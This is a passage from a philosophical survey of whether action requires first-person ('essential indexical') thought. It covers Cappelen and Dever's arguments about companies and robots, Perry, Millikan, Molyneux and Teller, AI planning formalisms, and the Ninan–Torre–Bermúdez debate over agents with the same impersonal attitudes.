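| It comes from a source that informs the thinker only about himself. | Apple may have special access to its own profits, but it could act just as well after reading them in a newspaper. |

Anscombe held that agents know what they are doing without observation, so someone might object that Apple only seems to act. Cappelen and Dever answer that Apple passes this test. It learns of Samsung's new phone from a press conference, but it doesn't normally have to find out that it is releasing one of its own. They admit that a rogue spokesman with the authority to announce a product could release a phone without Apple's knowing. But a distracted person can also press a button without knowing it, and they count that as an action too, though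 Anscombe would deny that it is intentional.

Cappelen and Dever also consider the more general worry that the more closely companies resemble people, the more reason there seems to be to say that companies have first-person states too. They think anyone can see the similarity, whatever their beliefs about the first person. If they are wrong, they would settle for the conclusion that having first-person states makes no substantive difference.

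### Borrowed first-person thoughts

Suppose Apple's board decides that the owner of a particular leaking warehouse should repair its roof, but nobody at the company realises that Apple is the owner. The company is in the same position as the unaware shopper, and the roof will keep leaking. A new entry in the files, "Apple owns the warehouse", would solve the problem without an "I" or a "we". Although this seems to support Cappelen and Dever, the entry leads to repairs only because someone reads it and thinks something like "I work for Apple, so I should call a roofer".

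One could object that Apple and Stobs rely on the first-person thoughts of the people who work for them. Cappelen and Dever reply that this objection concedes their main point, because if Apple acts without first-person thoughts of its own, then an agent can act without having them. This leaves only the weaker claim that every action requires someone, though not necessarily the agent, to have a first-person thought.

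They then argue that Perry's case doesn't support this weaker claim. They imagine a person whose limbs contain gnomes, which move her arm and finger when she wants to press a button. If Perry had ended his story by saying that one of his gnomes had acquired a new belief about how many fingers it had, his readers would have been baffled. The story is not evidence about what goes on in gnomes, so there is no reason to insist that the gnomes have first-person thoughts. The gnomes might be little computers, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that neurons are gnomes of this kind.

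The same reply applies to companies. Apple might authorise a program to buy Yahoo if Yahoo's shares fall below a certain price. If a disaster then killed every member of Apple and the price fell, Apple would take over Yahoo, although nobody was alive to think "we should buy now". People authorised the program, so a determined opponent can say that it carries out their earlier thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a company whose members have only ever been robots or programs.

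Their answer refutes the general principle that an agent can act only if its parts have first-person thoughts, since people act and their neurons have no such thoughts. It is less clear whether this helps with actual companies, because the employees who carry out Apple's decisions have first-person thoughts and seem to need them to recognise which instructions are theirs. An all-robot company would avoid this difficulty, but those who doubt that Apple acts will doubt even more that a robot company does.

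### What a fielder does not need to know

Someone who accepts all this about companies might still think creatures with bodies are different. Perry, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, says that to use a fax machine he has to know where the buttons are relative to *him*, not just where they are in the building.

Cappelen and Dever see this as another instance of the overrepresentation fallacy. Success with the machine depends on where the buttons are relative to Perry, but it doesn't follow that he must represent this. Their own example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. He has to run so that the tangent of the angle at which he sees the ball rises at a constant rate. If the ball is at height *h* and horizontal distance *d* from him, and the angle of elevation is *θ*, then

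tan *θ* = *h* / *d*.

If the tangent rises at a constant rate *c* from the moment of the hit, then tan *θ* = *ct* at time *t*, and so

*d* = *h* / (*ct*).

When the ball comes down and *h* reaches zero, *d* is also zero, so the player is standing where it lands (ignoring his own height). Few players have beliefs about the rate at which a tangent changes. Cappelen and Dever add that even the unconscious parts of a player's visual system need not represent that rate. Something between his eyes and his legs only has to make him speed up or slow down appropriately.

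A person using a fax machine may similarly have to move her hand the right distance from her body, but she need not have any belief about that distance. According to the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book claims that she needs to represent only the buttons and their objective positions. The reviewer asks how she could find the buttons except by seeing and feeling their direction and distance from herself. But he distinguishes experience, which presents things from a point of view, from the first-person concepts that people may or may not apply to it. He therefore agrees that someone can operate a fax machine without an indexical thought.

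The example shows only that the inference is bad, not that people fail to represent where they are. Cappelen and Dever do suspect that much ordinary human action is impersonal. When a car skids, they think, the driver rights its course without first forming an intention about her arms or even the steering wheel. They admit that this is an armchair suspicion. A different approach is to build the agent's place in the world into its design, as they do with a robot called Robbie and as Ruth Millikan had proposed for the first person in general.

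### "François is to duck" as a conclusion

On Cappelen and Dever's view, François's practical reasoning could end in the thought "François is to duck". Castañeda would classify this thought as a prescription unless François thinks of himself as himself. For Castañeda, the prescription would differ in content from the intention "I to duck", and only the intention could lead François directly to action. On the action inventory model, François and a bystander can have exactly the same thought, but only François ducks, because his ducking is in his inventory of actions and the bystander can't perform it.

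The model develops the suggestion, made earlier against Castañeda, that a thought leads to action because it is connected to the thinker's body, not because it contains "I". The inventory provides that connection.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer objects that the book does not discuss deliberation. A person who deliberates compares options that all match something in her inventory, so she cannot use the inventory to choose between them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that her desires determine her choice, and that the comparison can be impersonal. François can weigh "François ducks" against "François runs for the door" and prefer whichever is more likely to keep François alive, without asking which of the people in the room he is.

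The reviewer also doubts that the result of such a comparison would be an intention. When Margo decides to play tennis, she seems to intend *her own* playing. He finds it strange to say that he could intend to undertake Saul Kripke's action of releasing Kripke's unpublished papers, though he might intend to do something that would get Kripke to release them. Yet in the action inventory model, people have many such intentions about others, which simply don't lead to action. Cappelen and Dever could call these wishes and reserve "intention" for those that match an action in the person's inventory. "François is to duck" would then be an intention in François and a wish in the bystander, although both have the same thought about François.

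## Agents whose place in the world is built in, not represented

In the action inventory model, François's ability to duck, rather than anything in the thought "François is to duck", ties that thought to him. Some philosophers who do think that Perry discovered something important about action hold a similar view. They think an agent can use information only if it is tied to him in the right way, but that the tie may lie in how he is built or in the role one of his mental states plays, rather than in an indexical. Perry was one of the first to develop this idea.

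### Rain in Z-land

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry describes reaching for a cup of coffee. How far and in what direction he has to move his arm depends on where the cup is in relation to him. He learns this by looking. But he is not in his own field of vision, so nothing in his visual experience stands for him. How can he learn from it where the cup is in relation to him?

Perry approaches the question through talk about the weather. His son looks out of the window in Palo Alto and says "It's raining". Rain falls in some places and not in others, so the remark is true only if it is raining in Palo Alto, although no word in it refers to Palo Alto. Perry calls the place an unarticulated constituent of what his son said. His son could easily have mentioned it. If he had just been on the phone to Nebraska, he might have meant that it was raining there, and Perry would have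 had to ask which place he meant.

Perry then imagines people who could not have mentioned the place. They live in Z-land, never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for where they live. When one of them sees rain and says "It's raining", the others close their windows and call off their picnics. Only the weather in Z-land prompts the remark, and the remark affects only what people do in Z-land, so they need no word for the place and no idea of it. In Perry's terms, their thoughts *concern* Z-land without being *about* it.

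This works only as long as they stay isolated. Suppose a Z-lander gets a telephone, and a stranger calls from somewhere else and tells him that it is raining. He runs to close his windows, though it is dry where he is. To avoid this mistake he has to distinguish rain here from rain elsewhere, and for that he needs some way of thinking about the place where he is.

Reaching for the coffee cup resembles talking about the weather in Z-land. Perry's eyes and arm are parts of one body, so what he sees guides his own arm and no one else's. He does not have to identify the person near the cup with the person about to reach for it. In the supermarket, he does have to work out that he is the shopper making the mess, because a trail of sugar can come from anyone's cart.

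Perry's account of the weather sentences is controversial. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) calls the arguments for it inconclusive at best, and proposes that "It's raining" expresses something neutral about location, although listeners typically look for a location. A similar view of action would make the content of Perry's reaching neutral about who reaches, like the "doables" that Small thinks people intend. On Perry's account, the content would include Perry, although nothing in his thought stands for him. Either way, he can reach for the cup without representing himself.

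### Why a pointing finger is a bad model

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990, later revised), Millikan accepts that the shopper needs a thought with a special role in action, but she denies that this thought is indexical.

She suspects that philosophers picture an indexical as a pointing finger, which shows the way from here to a thing. But an indexical only has a certain relation to what it refers to, and "I" is related to a person by having been produced by them. Someone who comes across the word has his own relation to it. To act on the person referred to, he would have to work out from these two relations how he himself is related to that person, and often he can't. Suppose he receives an undated postcard from Barcelona that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", signed by Alvin. He knows that Alvin wrote the "I" and that he himself is holding the card, but he can't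 work out from this where Alvin is.

Perception usually shows where things are, but Millikan thinks this is not because it is indexical. Someone who sees a vase through trick mirrors has an experience that the vase caused, but reaches for it in the wrong place. Indexicals can also refer to kinds, as "that colour" does, and a kind isn't in any direction from anyone. Conversely, much of what an agent must take into account has nothing to do with pointing, such as how heavy a sack is for someone of her strength or how far she can jump.

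Millikan also points out that an indexical does not reveal its own reference. A listener understands "here" only if he already knows where the speaker is. If someone shouts "here" in the dark, the word is useless to a listener who can't tell where sounds come from because he is deaf in one ear. If thoughts contained indexicals, a thinker would have to find out the context of a thought and then use it to work out whom the thought was about, but nobody does this with the thought "I".

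### An active name for oneself

Millikan concludes that a thinker's "I" is more like a private proper name than an indexical. Her own, which she writes as "@RM", refers to Ruth Millikan every time she uses it, whatever the context. The term might look indexical to a god who read minds and found it in every head. The god would have to check whose head it was in to know whom it referred to, whereas the thinker does not. Similarly, an observer can tell from a chameleon's back what colour the animal has been sitting on, but the colour does not mean this to the chameleon.

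@RM is special because of its connection with her abilities. It names a person whose movements she knows how to control directly. She may have other names and descriptions for that person without knowing they refer to the same one. If she hears that a bear is approaching the woman in Bruno's favourite berry patch, she will not run until she connects this description with @RM. Her explanation of the bear case has the same steps as Perry's explanation of the supermarket case, but it ends with a name that has a special role rather than with an indexical.

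So Millikan rejects the *essential indexical* but not first-person thought. This matters to the dispute with Cappelen and Dever because an explanation that reports François's belief as "François is in danger" may look impersonal even if the name he thinks with is his active name for himself.

In the revised paper Millikan goes further and suspects that people's intentions do not routinely represent the people who have them at all. Someone talking to himself may say "And now to bed", without a pronoun. Her model is the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees the direction of nectar in relation to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the sun, because a bee could not change any part to give the direction in relation to the moon instead. Millikan thinks her own intentions need not represent her for much the same reason, since they are there to guide only her own actions.

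She calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations" because they describe and direct at once. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail indicates danger and gets other beavers to dive. On her view, an intention also represents what the agent will do and brings it about, which is close to what Gjelsvik says about actions. But Gjelsvik thinks the content has to include "I", and the bee dance suggests that it doesn't have to.

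### A file that routes instructions

Lewis says that a man who believes his own trousers are on fire self-ascribes the property of wearing burning trousers. Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, object that Lewis never explains what self-ascribing a property is, so his account uses the notion that needed explaining. They ask instead how an engineer could build a robot that behaved like Perry.

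In their model, the agent keeps a file on each thing it has encountered, with one part for beliefs about the thing and another for objectives. When the agent comes to believe that two files are about the same thing, it links them, and whatever is in one then counts as being in the other. One file has the heading "Designated Agent". Practical reasoning ends in conclusions of the form "Instruct agent A to do B". If A's file is linked to the Designated Agent file, the instruction goes down an internal channel and the agent carries it out. If not, the instruction goes out on an external channel, like an announcement over a loudspeaker.

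The supermarket case then runs roughly like this:

1. Perry sees the sugar and opens a file headed "messy shopper".
2. He enters an objective in it, that this person patch the leaking bag.
3. The file has no link to the Designated Agent file, so the instruction is for the external channel, and he goes looking for someone to tell.
4. He sees a man in a loud shirt in a mirror, notices the leaking bag, and links the man's file to the messy shopper's.
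5. He waves his arm, sees the man in the mirror wave, and links the man's file to the Designated Agent file.
6. The instruction to patch the bag now goes down the internal channel, and he patches it.

Cappelen and Dever's inventory model explains why the unaware shopper does not right his sack, but in that model his intention about the shopper produces no action. In Molyneux and Teller's model, the same intention leads him to go round the counter. The two channels also suggest why the shop assistant, who endorses "you to right it", speaks while Perry, who endorses "I to right it", moves, a question Castañeda left open.

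Molyneux and Teller argue that Perry's new belief counts as first-personal because of its link to a file that triggers action. People naturally assume the reverse, that the belief led him to act because it was first-personal. Molyneux and Teller add that the link changes his belief and his objective in a single step, so the new belief does not cause the new objective. They also credit Perry's later work with the view that the function of the first person matters, not the word. A speaker like Tarzan can express a first-person thought by saying "Tarzan hungry!".

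Molyneux and Teller use another example to show which acts need a first-person belief. Perry works for a lottery and has to send out the winnings. He learns that a Mr. Perry has won and posts the money to the address on record, without realising that he is the winner. So he can benefit himself without a first-person belief about who has won. Had he realised, he might have posted the money to the same address, but they count that as a different act, because he would have meant to enrich himself rather than pay a stranger. In both cases the instruction to post the money goes down the internal channel, so Perry can route the posting correctly even if he is wrong about who the winner is.

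The model is deliberately crude, and its makers do not claim that people work this way. It handles only simple thoughts about particular things, and they leave the workings of the internal channel to engineers and psychologists. But it shows that a system can produce the whole pattern of Perry's behaviour with ordinary files and a routing rule.

### Action terms that name no agent

A machine that has no other agents to instruct does not need even the routing rule. Artificial intelligence researchers have built many such machines, usually without an interest in the essential indexical.

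The situation calculus is a logical notation for reasoning about how actions change things. In the version that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published in 1969, the expression *result*(*p*, *a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results when person *p* does action *a* in situation *s*. Later versions for a single robot leave out the person. They write

*do*(*pickup*(parcel), *s*)

for the situation that results when the robot picks up the parcel in *s*. A simple rule about when it can do so might be

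*Poss*(*pickup*(*x*), *s*) ↔ *Near*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬*Heavy*(*x*).

Here "near" means near the robot and "heavy" means too heavy for the robot, although no symbol stands for the robot. A planning program can derive that *pickup*(parcel) achieves the goal and pass this on to the motors. The conclusion names no agent and doesn't need to, because only one machine will ever execute it. (The commands that a language-model agent sends to its tools often leave out the agent too.) If an engineer adds a second robot, the notation becomes inadequate, as "It's raining" did for the Z-lander with a telephone. The engineer then has to add the missing argument place and write *pickup*(*r*, *x*) and *Near*(*r*, *x*, *s*).

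Philip Agre and David Chapman left out the agent for a different reason in *Pengi* (1987), which describes a program that plays a video game. In the game, bees chase the player's penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block at it. A conventional program of the time would have named every block and bee, stored their coordinates and calculated a plan. Agre and Chapman thought this was too slow and mostly unnecessary. Pengi instead registers things by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing, for example as "the-block-I'm-pushing" or "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me".

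These phrases are hyphenated because they are the designers' labels and have no structure inside the machine. Part of Pengi's circuitry responds to whichever bee is on the other side of the block, but no part of it corresponds to the "I" or "me" in the label. Because the response doesn't depend on which bee it is, one circuit works for all of them. Perry's infants are efficient in the same way, since the same reflex feeds each of them. But such a machine has no obvious way to use information about things that currently have no relation to it, such as a report that a particular bee is slower than the others.

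### A logic for relative and absolute knowledge

Lespérance and Levesque (1995), in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, argue that the knowledge needed for action is generally indexical rather than objective. A robot that knows where an object is relative to itself can usually go and pick it up without knowing its absolute position. They develop a logic that can express both kinds of knowledge.

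In outline, they evaluate every formula at an index ⟨*w*, *a*, *t*⟩, consisting of a world, an agent and a time. This is a centred world in all but name. The term "self" refers to *a* and the term "now" refers to *t*. For each index, the theory specifies which other indices are compatible with what *a* knows at *t*. Then

Know(φ) is true at ⟨*w*, *a*, *t*⟩ if and only if φ is true at every index compatible with what *a* knows there.

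The agent may differ from one compatible index to the next, since someone may not know who he is. The logic can therefore distinguish two things that Perry might know in the supermarket:

- Know(Messy(self)) means that he knows that he himself is making a mess.
- ∃*x*(*x* = self ∧ Know(Messy(*x*))) means that there is someone, in fact himself, whom he knows to be making a mess.

Ability is defined in terms of knowledge. Roughly, an agent can achieve a goal by an action if he knows what the action is, that he can perform it, and that the goal will hold afterwards.

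Suppose a robot is somewhere on a large grid. It has lost track of its position and of the direction it is facing, but its rangefinder shows a parcel three squares ahead. Two of the possibilities compatible with what it knows are:

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | (2, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Direction it faces | north | east |
| Parcel's position | (2, 8) | (10, 1) |
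| Parcel in relation to the robot | three squares ahead | three squares ahead |

The last row is the same in every possibility, so the robot knows that the parcel is three squares ahead of self. It does not know the parcel's coordinates, but moving forward three times and then picking up the parcel would work in every possibility, so the robot can get it.

Now suppose that the robot knows the parcel's coordinates, (10, 1), and knows that it is facing east, but might be at either (7, 1) or (12, 1). In the first case it has to go forward three squares, and in the second it has to turn round and go two. No fixed sequence of moves works in both. If it learns from a sign that it is at (7, 1), it can subtract 7 from 10 and work out that the parcel is three squares ahead. Lespérance and Levesque's earlier paper *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* uses a similar example, in which a robot navigates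 with a map, to show why a single formalism should connect relative and objective knowledge.

The theory uses the word "self" in these formulas to describe the robot. The robot satisfies "Know(the parcel is three squares ahead of self)" if its rangefinder works, whether or not it stores any symbol for itself. The commands FORWARD and PICKUP don't name an agent either. The logic thus supports the claim that action typically depends on first-person *knowledge*, but leaves open what the robot needs inside it to have that knowledge.

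### The present time changes

A robot can rely on always being itself, but it cannot rely on its always being noon. Ismail, in *Now*, a paper on artificial intelligence that draws on Millikan, therefore treats "I" and "now" differently. In a language that only one agent thinks in, "I" is a constant, "psychologically marked for action", and not an indexical. But the time of thought keeps changing, so Ismail holds that "now" in such a language is a real indexical. In the notation of Lespérance and Levesque, he gives a plan for crossing the road:

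if(At(now, WALKLIGHTON), CROSS, noOp)

When the agent carries out the plan, it crosses if the light is on and otherwise does nothing. The plan contains the term "now" but no term for the agent.

If a robot stores sentences with "now" in them, they can go out of date at any moment. Ismail reports that Lespérance and Levesque suggest storing "the light is on at *t*<sub>17</sub>" together with "now = *t*<sub>17</sub>", so that only the second sentence has to change as time passes. He doubts that a thinker's beliefs work this way, because the robot would keep losing a belief about the time without any memory of having had it. He proposes moving "now" from the agent's beliefs to a lower layer that handles perception and movement.

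Millikan thinks that not even "now" is indexical in thought. In a full-size cross-stitch pattern, one centimetre of paper stands for one centimetre of cloth, and nobody calls the pattern indexical. Similarly, the time of the beaver's splash stands for the time of the danger, and the time of the professor's thought stands for the time of the meeting. An alarm clock set for noon would get the professor out of his chair in the same way.

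Whoever is right about the word "indexical", the professor's case requires more than the coffee cup case did. Perry's eyes and arm stay together because they are parts of the same body, but something has to update the professor's belief about what time it is, and at noon that belief was out of date.

### Robbie's label

Cappelen and Dever describe a robot, Robbie, which they think acts without any first-person states. Electric currents trigger its basic movements, and programs combine these into walking and lifting. From its cameras, microphones and GPS receiver, Robbie builds a map of the world, with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. Robbie is on the map too, as another object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, it finds the book nearest to R, closes the gap between R and the book, and carries the book to the table.

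Cappelen and Dever concede that at this stage Robbie may only be following orders. They therefore give Robbie goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be, and have it monitor its surroundings and start making changes by itself. They see no reason to deny that Robbie then acts, though in their view there is "no sense in which he knows *which object he is*".

R is a label like any other on the map, but the program uses it differently. If a technician accidentally swaps the labels of a chair and a lamp, Robbie may bring someone the wrong piece of furniture. If the technician swaps the labels of the chair and Robbie, Robbie will plot a route from the chair to the book and then follow it from wherever Robbie is really standing. The program starts every route at R, and R gets its coordinates from a receiver in Robbie's own body. R therefore has much the same role as Millikan's @RM or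 the Designated Agent file.

Robbie could even get into the shopper's position. Suppose it has the goal of stopping oil leaks, and a ceiling camera adds the entry "robot dripping oil" to the map. If the program does not identify this robot with R, Robbie may drive about looking for it. The missing information, "R is the robot dripping oil", contains no "I", but it stops the chase only because the program gives R its special role.

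Cappelen and Dever reply that Robbie has first-person beliefs only if that means "whatever sorts of beliefs suffice to bring about action". They also argue that Robbie could do without R by tracking its arms instead of itself. If the arms were fixed in place, it would not have to track them either. A gripper could close whenever an object reached certain coordinates. These would be the gripper's own coordinates, but nothing in Robbie would represent that fact. The programmers would be relying on the gripper to stay where it was, as the Z-landers rely on staying in Z-land.

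### Two robots with one map and one program

The original Robbie's program has "R" written into it. Robbie doesn't need information that it is R, since no other machine runs the program. Suppose a second robot, labelled S, runs a copy of the program, and both robots consult a shared map of a corridor. Robbie is at 0 metres, S is at 5, and a book is at 3.

The program calculates the distance from R to the book, 3 − 0 = 3, and orders a move of 3 metres forward. Robbie arrives at the book. The second robot carries out the same order and ends up at 8 metres, further from the book than before. If S replaced R in the program, the distance would be 3 − 5 = −2. The second robot would then reach the book, but Robbie would back away from it to −2.

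A better program works out which robot should go. Robbie is 3 metres from the book and S is 2 metres away, so both robots conclude "S is to fetch the book". Like the unaware shopper's conclusion, this one is correct and identifies the right agent. But if the robots have only the shared map, program and conclusion to act on, either both will set off or neither will. The engineer has to add something that differs between them.

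| Addition | Why only S fetches the book | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A memory entry giving the robot's own label | Each robot compares the "S" in the conclusion with its own entry. | The entry could be false. |
| A receiver that lets through commands for one label only | Robbie's receiver blocks a command addressed to S. | An engineer could fit the wrong receiver. |
| A sensor with a range of 2.5 metres, and a rule to fetch any book it detects | S is close enough to detect the book and Robbie is not. | The sensor could misjudge the distance. |

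Only the memory entry looks like a belief about which robot contains it. A robot can use the entry as a premise, lose it, and recover it by moving an arm and checking which labelled object on the map moved, just as Perry waves at the mirror. The entry also passes the test that Millikan's bee dance suggests, because it could have contained "R" instead of "S". The receiver is closer to the action inventory, since S goes because it is the robot that responds to that command. With the sensor, the robots no longer need the conclusion about S, and each is again like Perry reaching for his cup.

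So two robots with one map need some tie between the shared information and the individual machine, but they don't necessarily need to represent that tie. An engineer would store it as a memory entry if it was likely to change, for instance if the robots swapped labels every morning. A robot with a fixed receiver would then need a new part each day, but one with a memory entry could find out its label by moving its arm.

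### Does defining the first person by its role make it trivial?

Cappelen and Dever say they would accept that action requires first-person beliefs if "first-personal" just meant "sufficient to bring about action". The claim would then be true by definition and of no interest. Molyneux and Teller raise the same worry about their own model, asking whether they have explained any more than Lewis did if all they have said about the Designated Agent file is that instructions to it go down the internal channel.

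They answer that the file does much more than trigger movement. It also takes part in practical reasoning through its links with other files, and the agent can discover which links to make. A single link changes both a belief and an objective. In a richer model, perception would add information directly to the file, such as that a large red object is five feet away. The definition therefore picks out a role in a whole system, and a state could trigger an action without having that role. In Cappelen and Dever's example of a nose-scratching creature, the belief that two and two make four helps cause the movement, but that belief is not about the creature, and perception does not update it with information about the creature's surroundings.

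This reply gives "first-personal" real content, but if a first-person state has to have all these connections, some agents may act without one. The robot with the fixed gripper seems to be an example. A defender could say that the robot's information about the object is first-personal because the robot uses "at those coordinates" as "within my grasp". But then almost any state that guides movement will count as first-personal, and the definition is close to trivial again.

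The two robots suggest a way to identify first-person information without mentioning action. Suppose someone copies S's memory into Robbie. Both "S is at 5 metres" and "Own label: S" were true in S, but only the first is still true in Robbie. The second is first-personal in Lewis's sense, because its truth depends on who has it. Because the test doesn't mention action, whether any action needs such an entry is a substantive question, and the robots with fixed receivers manage without one.

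By this test the original Robbie's "R" is not first-personal, despite its role, because "R is at 0 metres" stays true in any machine that stores it. The second robot could not safely copy the program, which starts every route from R, but a program is neither true nor false. So Cappelen and Dever are right that Robbie's map contains no first-person beliefs, though something in Robbie does play the role of such a belief, as the role theorists say.

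## Whether agents with the same impersonal attitudes can act differently

Two robots that share a map, a program and the conclusion "S is to fetch the book" will both set off or both stay put, unless something else differs between them. Defenders of the essential indexical have a similar argument about people. In outline, it runs:

1. Two agents share every impersonal belief and desire that bears on what to do.
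2. They act differently.
3. If those attitudes fully explained what one of them did, the other would have done it too.
4. So the attitudes do not fully explain what either of them did.

If two agents with the same impersonal attitudes act differently, those attitudes don't fully explain their actions, but this leaves open what else is needed. One agent might be stronger than the other or have different habits, and neither difference is a first-person thought. A defender of the essential indexical therefore has to add that only a first-person thought would complete the explanation.

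### A bear, a fire and a mistake about identity

In Dilip Ninan's version, A and B both think that a bear is attacking A, and they share their other relevant beliefs and desires, but A curls up in a ball and B runs away. Ninan relies on a principle he calls Explanation, which Cappelen and Dever quote: if someone's beliefs and desires explain why he did something, then anyone else with the same beliefs and desires will do it too, other things being equal.

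In Stephan Torre's version, David's pants catch fire and Susan sees it happen. David says "My pants are on fire", then stops, drops and rolls. Susan says "Your pants are on fire" and runs for the extinguisher. Torre argues that people with different first-person beliefs are disposed to act differently, and that explaining this requires a difference in the content of their beliefs. His conclusion is about content, so it belongs with what Stokke calls Exceptionalism. But if he is right, impersonal contents cannot explain why David rolled and Susan ran.

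José Luis Bermúdez starts with one agent and asks whether someone else could have had the same attitudes without acting. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book of that name, set out his premises:

1. No set of attitudes correctly reconstructs an agent's practical reasoning if someone could hold all of them and not perform the action.
2. Someone who holds every attitude in an impersonal rationalization will not act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
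3. For any impersonal rationalization, someone could hold all its attitudes and still believe that she is not that person.

He concludes that impersonal rationalizations are necessarily incomplete. François might believe that a bullet is about to hit François and want it to miss, but stay on his feet because he thinks he is somebody else.

Cappelen and Dever take the differences among their critics' responses as a sign that there never was a good argument for the essential indexical. But the responses have more in common than Cappelen and Dever suggest, because Ninan, Torre and Bermúdez all rely on the idea that attitudes which explain an action should produce it in anyone who has them.

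Cappelen and Dever make a stronger point when they question how much such pairs could prove. A single pair shows at most that *some* action requires a first-person thought. Even if every action belonged to such a pair, it would not follow that every action requires one, because the two agents' attitudes would differ if only one of them had a first-person thought. A may curl up because she thinks "I am A", while B runs away because she has the shared beliefs and *lacks* that thought. B's impersonal attitudes would then not fully explain her action, but the rest of the explanation would be the absence of that thought.

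### Different people, different abilities

Cappelen and Dever first answer that the agents differ in what they can do. Both have reason to bring it about that A curls up in a ball, but only A's action inventory includes that action.

Ninan objects that curling up, described without mentioning A, is also an action. A and B can both do it, and he thinks it absurd to deny that two people can ever do the same thing. Since both can curl up but only A does, a difference in ability does not explain why they act differently.

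Cappelen and Dever reply that two people can at most perform actions of the same type, and that there are many ways of sorting actions into types. "Action performed by A" is a type, but nobody expects B to perform an action of that type because she shares A's attitudes. Less trivially, A and B might share all their beliefs and desires while only A's action is dangerous, because only A's situation is. Attitudes were never meant to explain every similarity in what people do. Cappelen and Dever propose instead that people with the same beliefs, desires *and available actions* perform actions with the same content. They think this is enough for everyday explanation.

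They are right that Ninan has to restrict his principle to certain types of action. Whether an action is dangerous, for example, may depend on facts the agent knows nothing about. But A curls up deliberately, and why she did that instead of running is the kind of thing that beliefs and desires should explain.

Cappelen and Dever's own principle is also of little use for predicting what ordinary people do. If A's inventory of actions lists "A curls up" and B's lists "B curls up", A and B never have the same available actions, so we can never use the principle to predict what B will do from what A did.

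In a footnote, they come closer to what Ninan wants by suggesting that we group people by their attitudes "minus specification of agent". If A thinks that a bear is attacking A, and B thinks that a bear is attacking B, their beliefs match once we leave out the names, and we can expect both to curl up.

Grouping agents by their beliefs, with the names left out, works as long as they know who they are. Suppose John and Paul each have a leaking sack in their cart. John believes that John is making a mess, and Paul believes that Paul is making a mess, but Paul has forgotten that he is Paul. Their beliefs match once the names are left out, yet John stops his cart while Paul goes looking for Paul. To explain the difference, we have to mention whether each man takes his belief to be about himself. Cappelen and Dever would set the case aside because it involves confusion about identity, but then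 their grouping covers only agents who aren't confused about who they are.

Torre revises the case so that Susan can make David stop, drop and roll, either by casting a spell or through a wireless link from her neurons to his motor cortex, but doesn't know she can. "David stops, drops and rolls" is now in her inventory as well as his, and she and David have the same impersonal attitudes. The inventory model implies that she will make David roll, but she doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Torre thinks the agent must also have a first-person belief that the action is among her own available actions.

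The two robots with a wheel each also have the same abilities and impersonal information, but what each should do still depends on the probability it assigns to being A.

### Doing what one does not believe one can do

Cappelen and Dever accept that Torre's revised case is possible and needs a further explanation. A natural explanation is that Susan doesn't act because she doesn't believe she can. This suggests a general principle, which they call Control: to perform an action, an agent must believe she can perform it.

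They reject Control because people sometimes do what they believe they can't. Suppose Susan is exhausted during an ultramarathon and sure she can't finish, but she keeps running and finishes. We can still explain why she runs, since she wants to finish and running is how to do it. They also describe two philosophers who run. One is so influenced by W. V. Quine that she rejects all talk of what is possible, so she has no beliefs about what she can do. The other believes that there are no events and therefore that nobody ever runs.

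The case of the exhausted runner is enough to refute Control, even if one doubts that a philosopher loses her everyday beliefs by adopting such a theory, since she still laces up her shoes.

Cappelen and Dever then return to Torre's revised case and add that David doesn't believe he can stop, drop and roll either. In their view, he and Susan now have the same abilities and all the same attitudes, including first-person ones, but still act differently. If this leaves a gap in the explanation of action, it is as much a problem for defenders of first-person thought as for anyone else.

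This reply fails, because David and Susan's first-person attitudes are not the same. The addition removes a difference in their beliefs about their own abilities, but David still believes that his own trousers are on fire, and Susan does not believe that hers are. If she did, she would presumably drop and roll too. If David instead thought that the burning man was someone else, he might run for the extinguisher. Either way they would act alike, as Torre would expect. So Cappelen and Dever have refuted Torre's demand for a belief about one's abilities, but not the claim that a first-person belief explains why David rolls.

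They suspect that their opponents will always find another first-person difference, and ask why people may stipulate that two agents have no impersonal differences but not that the agents have no first-person ones. That complaint is fair in general, but here the first-person difference was part of Torre's story from the start.

Their better example is a race that David runs and Susan skips. Both are able to run it and able to skip it, though neither believes so. Here their first-person beliefs and desires can match, because each thinks "I am in a race" and wants to finish. So even a full set of beliefs and desires, including first-person ones, may not settle how someone will act. A defender can say that David intends to run and Susan intends to skip, but this doesn't explain why they formed different intentions.

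The race still doesn't refute Ninan's principle, which applies only when other things are equal. David habitually runs and Susan habitually skips, so other things are not equal.

### How much habit can explain

Cappelen and Dever also use habit to explain Torre's revised case. Babies have many abilities but no information about those abilities. They flail about, hit on something that works, and become disposed to try that sort of thing again, without needing any belief about it. Of two people who can wiggle their ears, one may do it habitually and the other may never think of trying. Susan has never done magic, so it doesn't occur to her to make David roll by magic. Cappelen and Dever admit that her failure to do so would be more puzzling if she were a practising magician.

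This explains well why people don't use abilities they have never used before, but it explains the bear case less well. Suppose that A and B took the same safety course, which drilled each of them to curl up if a bear attacks her and to run for help if it attacks someone else, until both responses were automatic. They now have the same habits and the same belief that a bear is attacking A, but A should curl up and B should run. The habits are conditional, so each of them has to register whether she is the one being attacked.

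Cappelen and Dever could say that the habits differ, because A learned to curl up when a bear attacks A, and B learned to curl up when a bear attacks B. No "I" appears in either habit. But the instructor gave everyone the same instruction, and A and B would acquire these different habits from it only if each took "you" to mean herself. Alternatively, A's habit may be a response to the sight of a bear getting larger, which B does not see from where she is standing. That seems plausible for bears, but then A acts on what she sees from her own position, and their shared belief that a bear is attacking A no longer explains her action.

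Habit also can't easily explain things people do only once. A man who learns that he has won a raffle may be collecting a prize for the first time. One could credit him with a general habit of collecting what belongs to him, but he still has to recognise that the prize belongs to him. Habit can explain how people respond to a situation, but not how they recognise that the situation calls for that response from them.

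### Obstacles and missing premises

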